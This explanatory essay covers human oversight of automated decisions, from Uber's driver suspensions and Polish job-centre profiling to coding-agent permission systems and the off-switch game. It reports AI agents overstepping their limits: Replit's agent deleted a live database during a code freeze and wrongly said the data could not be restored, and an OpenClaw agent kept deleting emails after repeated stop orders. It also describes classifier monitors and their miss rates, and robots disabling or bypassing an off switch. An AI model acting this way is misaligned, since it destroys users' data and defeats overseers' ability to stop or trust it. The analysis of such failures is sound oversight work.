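### Uber's risk team in Kraków

SCHUFA had no human in its calculation. Uber said it had two, and Dutch judges disagreed about whether they counted.

Uber accused several drivers of fraud and cut off their access to its app, which ended their income from Uber. The company told the courts that its software only raised an alert. It said a specialist team then investigated, following internal protocols and considering facts beyond the software's output, and two members had to agree before Uber closed an account. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this as "meaningful human intervention", according to the law firm De Clercq.

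The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding on 4 April 2023. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, the risk team was in Kraków and, in the judges' view, Uber had not shown that the team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber could not give examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and then made its decision based on the conversation.

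*Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, explains that three of the four drivers had heard nothing from Uber before the final message, and the court held that software alone had decided their cases. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing the account. The court therefore found it plausible enough that a person had intervened in that case, and the driver lost on this point.

These findings rest largely on what Uber failed to prove. The team in Kraków may have studied every file carefully, but Uber didn't explain how the team's work had affected the outcomes. It is sensible to put the burden of proof on Uber, because a driver can't see how the company makes its decisions. An interview is also better evidence than a signature, since it can bring in facts that the software never had. But it isn't conclusive, because a company could interview every driver and then close every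 account that the software had flagged.

The court decided three related cases that day, against Uber and its rival Ola, and ordered both companies to disclose much of what the drivers had asked for. Metikoš reports that the explanation had to cover the factors in a decision and their relative weight, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. But the court held that this right exists only for solely automated decisions, so the driver whom Uber had interviewed was not entitled to the explanation the other three won.

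Metikoš objects that an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a human formally makes, and that the person affected has just as much interest in knowing how it works. He prefers the approach of the Austrian regulator, which in 2020 granted a request for information about a decision that was not fully automated. The *SCHUFA* ruling, eight months after the Amsterdam judgments, met part of his objection by treating an influential score as itself a decision. The ruling doesn't help where software and staff work so closely together that nobody can identify a separate score.

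In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber temporarily blocked drivers it suspected of fraud, and when it temporarily or permanently blocked drivers with low customer ratings. Uber called the fine disproportionate and said that its policies include human reviews and that it would appeal, Sterling reported for Reuters in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. In a separate collective action, WIE International, a foundation, alleges that Uber also breaks Article 22 when its software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides. No court has yet upheld that claim.

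A temporary block shows why the timing of human review matters. A reviewer who restores a driver's account after a week overrules the software, but the driver has still lost a week's income. The reviewer decides only whether the block continues, after the software has already imposed it.

### How often Polish clerks changed a category

Judges usually have to rely on a company's description of its procedures to infer what a human reviewer contributed, but researchers can count how often reviewers decide differently from the machine.

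Clerks rarely overrode the Polish system that sorted job seekers into three categories. A clerk interviewed each job seeker at a computer and entered the answers. The software scored each entry from 0 to 8 and chose the category from the total, according to GISWatch. Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz (2015), in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland*, reported that clerks could change the category but did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases, or about one in 170.

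As with the Spanish police who used VioGén, this figure alone doesn't prove that the clerks deferred to the computer. A clerk who didn't change a category may have agreed with it, or disagreed but not wanted to justify herself to her manager. Or she may have assumed that the computer was more likely to be right, which psychologists call automation bias. Only automation bias is deference in the ordinary sense, although a clerk who is afraid to disagree doesn't exercise much control either.

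Agreement is unlikely to explain the whole figure. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that in an official evaluation, 44 per cent of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. Staff with such a low opinion of the tool would presumably have corrected more than one category in 170 if doing so had been easy. This evidence is indirect, because the evaluation recorded the views of offices rather than individual clerks, and an office could find profiling useless even if the categories were accurate.

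The tool's designers meant it to be advisory, but research summarised by HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, found that many clerks treated the computer's decision as final. Others used the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and a third group adjusted it to suit what the unemployed person expected.

That last practice makes the override rate harder to interpret. Clerks entered the answers from which the software calculated the category, so a clerk who wanted a different result could perhaps get it by recording an answer differently, without using the official power to change the category. The 0.58 per cent would then leave out some decisions that a human had determined, and there would be no record of the clerk's influence to check.

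Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska, who has studied the system for years, thinks clerks relied on it too much, according to a seminar notice from the Austrian Academy of Sciences. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same algorithm, argues that earlier research focused on the limits of human attention and neglected the policies and organisations in which clerks work. On that view, an on-screen warning about automation bias would have done little for a clerk whose manager discouraged overrides.

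The system deprived job seekers of a right to appeal a wrong category, as Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska point out in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Single mothers, people with disabilities and people in rural areas were more likely to end up in the third category, which in practice reduced their chances of getting help.

### Judges with and without a risk score

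Distinguishing deference from agreement requires knowing what the human would have decided without the machine. A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, compared decisions made with and without one.

When the police arrest someone in Dane County, a judge decides at a first hearing whether to release the person on a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that helps with this decision, uses the person's age and criminal history to estimate the risk that she will miss a court date or commit a new crime. It comes with a recommendation, which the judge can ignore.

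The researchers calculated the PSA for every case but let chance determine whether the judge saw it. They could therefore check how often judges "agreed" with a recommendation that they had never been shown. The trial's published data cover 1,891 first arrests:

| | PSA withheld (943 cases) | PSA shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge chose a signature bond | 705 (75%) | 705 (74%) |
| Judge's choice matched the recommendation | 659 (70%) | 716 (76%) |

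Judges made the same choice as the computer in three cases out of four (right-hand column), but they would have done so in most of those cases anyway (left-hand column).

A₁ is the rate at which the human's decision matches the recommendation when she sees it, and A₀ is the rate when she doesn't. The override rate is 1 − A₁. The recommendation's influence on agreement is A₁ − A₀, which here is about 76 − 70, or six percentage points. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance in samples this large, but it is small. In Poland, A₁ was 99.4 per cent, but A₀ can't be worked out from the override rate, so the tool's influence could have been anything from slight to very large.

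Six points is a net figure. Some judges may have moved away from a recommendation while others moved towards it, and changes in opposite directions cancel out. Likewise, the share of signature bonds in the first row hardly changed, but some defendants might still have received a different decision in the other group.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reported the first results. It found that the PSA had little overall effect on judges' decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. It also found some evidence, described as only suggestive, that the PSA made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men whom it classed as risky.

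In the trial, the PSA recommended cash bail in more than a third of cases, and judges imposed it in about a quarter. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, found that seeing the recommendation didn't make judges' decisions more accurate, and that following it in every case would have made them less accurate. On these results, using the PSA to inform judges' decisions worked better than letting it determine them.

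The results are limited to one county and preliminary data. The judges saw the PSA in about half of their cases, so they could have learned how it tends to rate people and applied that knowledge to the rest, which would make its influence look smaller than it was. Accuracy is also difficult to measure, because nobody can observe how a defendant who had to post cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Finally, a busy clerk may respond quite differently from a judge, who is a senior official whose job is to exercise independent judgment.

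However, staff below the rank of judge can sometimes catch a machine's errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines workers who screened calls to a child-abuse hotline with the help of a risk score. Because of a technical fault, the system displayed some scores incorrectly. The workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's permission to override it. They could compare the score with the caller's account and other records, whereas the Patriot crews had little information besides the symbol on the screen.

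A bank could measure the influence of SCHUFA's scores in the same way, by hiding them from its loan officers in a random half of applications. The result would quantify "draws strongly", but it would not settle the legal question by itself, because someone would still have to choose how much influence is enough for a score to count as the decision.

### The law in December 2026

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since rewritten Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rules, in effect since February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful.

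The Act thus puts into statute roughly what the EU's regulators had put into guidelines. It also relaxes the rule on fully automated decisions, so a British company may now make most significant decisions by machine alone, provided that it tells the people affected and lets them respond, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information such as health data. British courts may take the *SCHUFA* judgment into account but don't have to follow it.

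The EU may relax its own version. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The proposed Article 22 would list when a company may make decisions solely by automated processing, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to such decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

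The list would barely change, so the reversed wording may matter less than another phrase in the proposal, which would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. At present, an applicant can challenge a lender's claim of necessity by arguing that its loan officers could have read her file.

None of this is law yet. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the EU's member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but talks on a final text can't begin until the European Parliament agrees its own. Article 22 therefore still applies in its original form, as the CJEU has interpreted it.

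The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. A separate article requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

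Under Article 22, some of an applicant's rights depend on the part a human plays in the decision. Article 14 places a duty on the system's maker whether or not a human makes each decision. Baum and Laux add that the two provisions call for people in different roles. Lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring someone in the loop, without whom there is no decision, while Article 14 requires someone who can correct a process that would otherwise continue. A bank may give both jobs to the same loan officer, which Baum and Laux warn is a design problem. She would then be responsible for noticing that the score had misled her.

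The duties for systems such as credit scoring were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in a companion bill, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal on that bill on 7 May 2026 (Truth on the Market, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, 2026). The deal moves the start date for these systems to 2 December 2027.

Article 14 comes closer than Article 22 to addressing whether the human had the time, information and authority to judge. But it requires designers to make good oversight possible, which is easier than getting people to practise it. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight required of them. Worse, in his view, the promise of a human overseer makes it easier for governments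 to adopt flawed algorithms. He would require an agency to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works, and to win public approval, before using the algorithm. Poland's employment offices could have gathered such evidence with a pilot in which half of the clerks chose a category before seeing the computer's choice.

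## Coding agents that ask for permission

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write software and run commands, such as those that test code, install packages or delete files. Some agents can't run a risky command until a person approves it. Others have only a written instruction to ask first, and in 2025 and 2026 two agents with such instructions deleted data that their users had told them to leave alone. Enforced approval can also fail, because people who see dozens of requests a day approve nearly all of them.

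### How an agent runs a command

A language model produces text and can't delete a file by itself. The software around it sends the model the user's request, along with standing instructions, earlier messages and the results of previous commands. The model replies with a message to the user or a command. If the reply is a command, the software runs it, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without a command.

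A user who wants the agent to ask first can write that instruction in the prompt, where it influences the model along with everything else in the prompt. She can also set a rule in the surrounding software, which checks each command before running it. The written instruction is informative input, however firmly she words it, while the rule creates a gate. Anthropic explains in its documentation that its coding agent, Claude Code, enforces the permission rules, whereas instructions in a prompt only shape what the model tries to do.

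Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's log of internal incidents, that shows the difference. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program's code, stored on the user's computer or on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those matching a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on her own machine.

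Suppose that she had also written "ask me before you delete anything" in her instructions:

1. The software sends the model her request and the instruction.
2. The model asks for a list of branches, and the software adds the list to the model's input.
3. The model replies with a question for the user or with the deletion command. It will usually ask, but it might treat "clean up" as the permission it needs.
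4. If the reply is the command, the software runs it, and the branches are gone before she has seen anything.

With a permission check, the first two steps are the same. When the model produces the deletion command, the software finds no rule that allows it, so it displays the command and waits for her answer, however long she takes. If she chooses "No", the command doesn't run. She can attach a comment, such as "only the local ones", which the software passes to the model as her reason. Her refusal determines what happens to that command, but her comment only informs what the model tries next.

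According to Anthropic, Claude Code by default denies any command that needs approval if nobody is there to answer, as in a scheduled overnight run.

The prompt also lets the user approve a command and stop being asked about similar ones. For shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), this choice applies to future sessions on the same project. One click can therefore authorise commands the user has never seen.

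### Two agents that had instructions to wait

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app with the agent on Replit, a website where people write and publish software. SFist (2025) reported that he had declared a code freeze, a period during which nobody may change the code, and that the agent had a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent still deleted the app's live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and nearly as many companies. Lemkin's company, SaaStr, said the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters.

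Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and said it "should never be possible". The agent told Lemkin he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it manually, according to Fortune (2025).

The agent's later messages attributed the deletion to panic. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model's explanation of its conduct is also generated text, and this model had just been wrong about the recovery. The deletion was possible because Replit apps used one database for both testing and live data, and the agent could change it. SaaStr adds that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so all eleven times Lemkin ordered the agent to stop, his order informed its decisions but did not determine them.

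A permission check on destructive database commands would have held this command until Lemkin answered. Replit instead restricted what the agent could reach by separating the development and live databases. According to its current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database, and the agent reads live data only through a read-only copy. A mistaken deletion in one of those sessions would destroy test data. SaaStr thought the separation would have prevented the loss, but that Replit still couldn't enforce a freeze on the code itself.

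In the other case, the user watched an agent delete her emails and couldn't stop it. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had connected her email to an agent running on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model operate its owner's computer. According to a post that Willison (2026) quotes, she asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to".

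This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox contained more text than the model could take in at once, so the software replaced the earlier part of the conversation with a shorter version, a process called "compaction". Yue said that her instruction was lost in the process. The agent then began deleting emails.

Her screenshot shows that she asked the agent what it was doing at 6:00 p.m., wrote "Do not do that" a minute later, and had written "STOP OPENCLAW" by 6:03. The agent kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and shut down its processes.

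Goldman (2026) wrote in Fortune that the agent deleted the entire inbox of Meta's safety director, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reported that it deleted hundreds of emails.

Compaction would explain why the agent lost the first instruction, but not why it continued after three orders to stop. Those messages may have waited in a queue while it worked, or the model may have received them and carried on. Yue also said she had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find, but might have missed one. Her orders in the chat had no effect on the agent, and she had to shut it down at the computer.

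The agent apologised and recorded a "hard rule" in its memory to show a plan and get explicit approval before acting. An agent's memory is text that the software gives the model to read. The new rule might last longer than the old one, but it is still an instruction, and the model might not follow it.

OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes a better place for such a rule, a check in the surrounding software that can hold commands until the owner approves them. With approval required, each deletion command would have waited for Yue. OpenClaw didn't ask for approval by default, according to a copy of the documentation from April 2026, but it is unclear which settings she had in February. She could also have given the agent read-only access to her mail, which was all it needed to make suggestions.

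### How people answer permission prompts

An enforced check makes the user's answer binding, so the check's value depends on how well she answers. Usage data in Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* show that Claude Code's users approved about 93 per cent of permission prompts. By August 2026, the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic attributes much of this to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them.

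These rates, like those of the Spanish police who used VioGén, prove little by themselves, because careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were harmless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what behaviour was being measured.

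Only 143 of them, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

These testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code, which may have made them careless. They also knew about the evaluation, which should have made them more careful. Even if developers at work rejected three times as many of the dangerous commands, they would still approve more than half.

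Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents before starting work, but only 3 per cent of its requests for individual permissions. A plan describes a whole task in ordinary language, so a user can compare it with what she wanted, whereas a single command may be hard to interpret. But people also reject plans because they prefer another approach, so the higher rejection rate isn't evidence that they catch more dangers.

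Many users turn the prompts off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that, among Claude Code users who had signed up since September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40 per cent.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic infers that experienced users have stopped approving each action and instead monitor the work, ready to step in. In Baum and Laux's terms, they have moved from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop".

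The figures fit that account, but they don't show that monitoring catches dangerous commands. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. The second, at 17 per cent, was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping a harmful action wasn't among the five main reasons listed, though some corrections may have stopped one. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

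Nobody has planted a dangerous command in front of people who are monitoring an agent, so it is unknown whether they would do better than 13.6 per cent. Anthropic describes this kind of supervision as fallible, because the user must be technical and attentive enough to notice that the agent is going off course. Yue noticed that her agent was going off course but couldn't stop it in time.

A figure from the same study seems relevant to Liu's claim about most human-in-the-loop systems. Claude classified nearly a million individual actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, and 73 per cent appeared to have a human in the loop "in some way". This loose sense of the phrase covers both people who must approve an action and people who merely take part in the conversation. Anthropic also found that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. So we can't tell from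 the figure how many of these agents could have acted without anyone's approval.

### A second model as the approver

Frequent prompts also prevent a user from starting a long task and walking away. Anthropic gave this as a reason, in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, for introducing a mode in March 2026 in which another model reviews the agent's actions. Osmani explains in *Agentic Autonomy Levels* that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar option called Auto-review, which delegates final approval to a separate reviewer agent.

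In the original version of Claude Code's auto mode, actions that only read files ran without review. Edits inside the project folder also ran without review, because developers can inspect and undo them later. Most other actions went to a classifier, a model that decided whether to allow them. The classifier received the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent couldn't persuade it to allow a command. A quick first stage erred towards blocking, and a second stage reasoned more carefully about the actions the first had flagged.

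The classifier would block deletion of the shared branches because the request was vague and the action was destructive. The agent would then look for a safer approach or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

If the classifier returns no verdict on an action it should review, the software denies the action. Auto mode therefore meets Liu's two conditions for those actions, since the judgment comes before the action and the system can't proceed without it. But a model makes the judgment, and the user can only veto.

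Anthropic ran auto mode on the same 1,053 dangerous commands it had shown to the testers, and auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. The overlap, partly worked out by subtraction from Anthropic's totals, was:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Requiring both the tester and auto mode to approve would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. For people as inattentive as these testers, adding a prompt to auto mode would have meant a lot more clicking and almost no extra safety. Willison, an independent developer, agrees that auto mode is better than constant approval but points out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands still got through.

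Auto mode did somewhat worse on real commands issued by agents. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which an agent tried to do something dangerous that its user had not authorised, and the original classifier missed about nine of them (17 per cent). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, when a user asked an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, both the agent and the classifier treated the request as permission to overwrite the code's shared history, which she hadn't mentioned.

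The original classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. That is tolerable because the agent usually needs only one more attempt after a mistaken block. The error can't be reversed when a Patriot battery shoots down an aircraft misidentified as a missile.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

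This comparison is less convincing than the experiment because users chose their own mode and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the system flagged 1,000 manual ones and 3,000 automatic ones. Serious harm would have occurred in 63 manual sessions and 72 automatic ones, so auto mode would look slightly worse. Anthropic doesn't give the totals needed to rule this out.

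On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for most individual and team plans, and by November it was the default for interactive terminal sessions on nearly every plan. The case for this is strong for users who approve prompts without reading them, and stronger for those who have turned prompts off. It is weaker for users who read every command, for whom Anthropic's engineers wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression". The company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

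Many programmers also submit finished changes as pull requests, which colleagues can review before the changes join the shared code. That review comes too late to prevent damage from commands that have already run, such as one that deletes a database.

### Approval by a separate component

Cheng and Cheng propose moving approval from individual agents to a component that serves a whole organisation. Developers now tend to write approval steps into each agent's workflow, so two agents in the same company may follow different rules. In their design, an agent that reaches a decision covered by the rules sends the component its proposed action and the relevant facts. The component determines whether a human must decide, who that should be and how to reach them, then returns an answer such as approve, reject or defer.

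With this component, an organisation that runs many agents can change a spending limit once instead of in twenty workflows, and can send a request to someone competent to judge it rather than to whoever started the agent. The component also records whether a person or an automated rule made each decision. The Dutch judges asked Uber what its human reviewers had contributed, and a record like this would help answer that question.

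Even with this separation, the approval is binding only if the software that carries out the action refuses to act without it. In this design, the agent sends the request and then continues according to the answer. If the software would act anyway, the arrangement depends on the agent following its instructions, as it did in Lemkin's and Yue's cases.

Cheng and Cheng also suggest using the records to reduce human involvement over time, since repeated approval of similar actions may indicate that the organisation can safely automate them. The experiment with the 1,053 testers is a reason for caution. Suppose that 1 per cent of a certain kind of action is dangerous, and that a reviewer approves every safe action and 86.4 per cent of the dangerous ones, as the testers did. After her approval, the chance that an action is dangerous is:

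(0.01 × 0.864) / (0.01 × 0.864 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.0087

Her approval lowers the risk only from 1 per cent to 0.87 per cent, so a long list of approvals may mainly reflect her tiredness. Before using those approvals as grounds for removing her, an organisation could test how reliable they are by occasionally planting a request she ought to refuse.

### Authority exercised beforehand

According to UT Austin's course slides on agent permissions, every permission system has to define what the agent can access and when it must ask. A person who sets the access limits well has fewer requests to answer later.

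*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) develops this into a general account of human authority over agents. Its example is a research leader whose agent sorts her messages, drafts replies and schedules meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. She would gain little from the agent if she approved each action, but if she only reviewed general patterns afterwards, she would learn too late that it had told a journalist about unpublished results.

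They propose that she set a "normative agenda" before the agent starts, a structured set of rules, constraints and values, and the conditions under which the agent must hand a decision back to her. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises the agenda for the next round. The proposal draws on Sheridan's account of a supervisor who plans, teaches, monitors, intervenes and learns. Because monitoring every action would defeat the purpose of an autonomous agent, most of her effort shifts to planning and teaching beforehand and to learning afterwards.

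This approach is appealing partly because she makes these decisions when she has time to think. She can also express aims that are too broad for any single approval, such as keeping her collaborators' trust. An agent might answer each message sensibly and still damage that trust over a month.

How firmly such an agenda binds the agent depends on whether software enforces each part or the model merely reads it. An instruction such as "Don't discuss unpublished work with journalists" can fail if the model misjudges a message. If the mail software won't send anything to an address outside her institution without her approval, that limit holds even when the model is wrong. Broad values are hard to enforce this way because no simple rule can determine whether a reply will damage a collaborator's trust in her. Baum and colleagues therefore call for mechanisms that contain the agent as well as ones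 that align it with her aims.

Yue had already tried part of this approach. With her instruction to wait, she had told the model clearly and in advance when to return the decision to her. The instruction failed because nothing outside the model enforced it.

The software around Claude Code enforces several limits on it. A user can forbid a type of command, and this rule overrides any rule that allows it. Anthropic also built a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the agent can read files and change those in its workspace but can't use the network by default. Permission prompts fell by 84 per cent because the sandbox already limited the harm the agent could do.

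These limits suit people who can't judge individual commands. Anthropic makes another agent, Claude Cowork, for office workers, who may not know what a line of shell code does. A permission prompt would give such users the authority to approve a command without the information they need to judge it. Cowork instead runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can access only the folders the user shares.

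Limits set in advance have drawbacks too. An agent without network access can't install a package it needs, and one confined to a folder can still ruin everything in it. Whoever sets the limits must also foresee what will matter, just as officers must when they prepare an Aegis ship's automatic responses.

Baum and colleagues argue that a person who sets an agent's limits remains answerable for what it does within them, even if she wasn't at fault, because she could have taken precautions. That seems reasonable if she understood the choices and had the power to make them. It is harder to accept for a customer like Lemkin, who didn't know that his test and live data shared one database.

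Cowork can give an agent permission to read and change the files in a folder but not to delete them, a precaution that an ordinary user can understand. An agent with that kind of access to Yue's inbox might have misfiled her emails, but it could not have deleted them.

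## The off-switch game, in which a human order is evidence

The limits on Claude Code hold because software outside the model enforces them. Some computer scientists have asked whether a machine could let people stop it without such enforcement, because being stopped would serve its own goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines this with a small mathematical model in which a human can press a robot's off switch, but the robot can disable the switch first.

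A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Stuart Russell, one of the paper's four authors, summed this up as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The robot in the game instead tries to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is, and her decision about the switch is evidence of it.

### Why the robot waits

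Suppose that a household robot finds a box of old papers and considers throwing it out. Write U for the value of this action to the owner, which is positive if the papers are rubbish and negative if she wants them. She knows U, but the robot has only probabilities for its possible values. It has three options:

- It can act without asking, which is worth E[U], the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities.
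- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The owner then either allows it, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

A perfectly rational owner allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting therefore yields U or 0, whichever is larger, and its average value is E[max(U, 0)].

For any U, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0. The same is true of their averages, so waiting is never worse than acting or switching off. It is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

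For example, let U be +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the owner stops the robot when acting would do harm.

The robot gains from waiting only because the owner's choice depends on U. If she tossed a coin instead, waiting would be worth half of −2, or −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a random shutdown to a lightning strike, which turns the robot off but carries no information about what she wants.

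*The Off-Switch Game* likens the argument for waiting to a theorem about the value of information. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes a decision worse on average, provided that the decision-maker maximises expected value and is certain to update its beliefs correctly (Neth 2025, *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*).

The off-switch game complicates Liu's contrast between informative and determinative judgment. Once the robot has chosen to wait, the owner's answer decides what happens to the box, so her input is determinative. But the robot waits because her answer is informative. It could have bypassed her, so she gets to decide only while the robot expects to learn something from her answer. The game also leaves out the possibility that the owner says nothing.

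### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose that the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the papers are rubbish or not. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 20 = 6 − 14e.

The best alternative is still to switch off, which is worth 0, so the robot waits as long as the owner's error rate, e, is below 3/7, or about 43 per cent.

A more confident robot is less tolerant. If U is +10 with probability 0.95, acting is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5e. The robot now waits only if e is below about 0.095. The same calculation for higher levels of confidence gives:

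| Robot's confidence that the papers are rubbish | Value of acting | Value of waiting if the owner never errs | Error rate above which the robot won't wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

Bayes' rule, which also applied to the remote assistant's answer about the school bus, explains the change. Take the robot that is 95 per cent confident and an owner who errs one time in ten. If she said "no", the robot's confidence would fall to (0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9), or about 68 per cent. Throwing the box out would still be worth about 0.4 on average, so the robot would do it even if she refused, and it gains nothing by asking her.

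Sometimes people would want this. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. The case for leaving the decision to a person depends on how reliably they would respond, as it did for the driver in the comparison of warnings with automatic braking.

A fixed error rate is a simplification. In the researchers' own version, the human errs less when more is at stake, and allows an action worth U to her with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a more erratic person. With β = 10, the owner would wrongly keep rubbish 27 per cent of the time and wrongly give up papers she wanted 12 per cent of the time. For the robot with 60 per cent confidence, waiting would be worth about 3.4, and it would ask her. For the robot with 95 per cent confidence, waiting would be worth about 6.8 and acting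 alone 8.5, so it would act alone. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the calculation to any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

The mistake can also be the assistant's. Neth considers an assistant that may mishear "yes" as "no" or the reverse. Suppose it is deciding whether to book a hotel whose value to its user is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking outright is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5, so asking stops being worthwhile if the assistant mishears more than about one answer in 80.

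Neth also doubts that every robot would value learning. A robot that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid information because it might mislead. And since exact updating is computationally intractable for large problems, a sophisticated robot should expect to make mistakes when it updates, which violates a condition of Good's theorem. Neth grants that nothing in the design of today's AI systems obviously corresponds to maximising expected value, so the game is a better description of machines that somebody might build than of those in use.

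In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra doubt, which designers might add to secure obedience, made it more willing to wait but worse at choosing what to propose. The loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

### When a robot should disobey

In the off-switch game, the human only accepts or rejects a proposal. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a human who gives a series of orders, each of which the robot may follow or ignore. It measures obedience as the probability that the robot follows an order, and compares the robot's results with those of a robot that always obeys.

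"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. If she sometimes errs, a robot that works out her preferences from all her orders so far can do better than one that carries out the latest order literally, but only by sometimes disobeying. The paper's example is a child in a self-driving car who accidentally switches it to manual.

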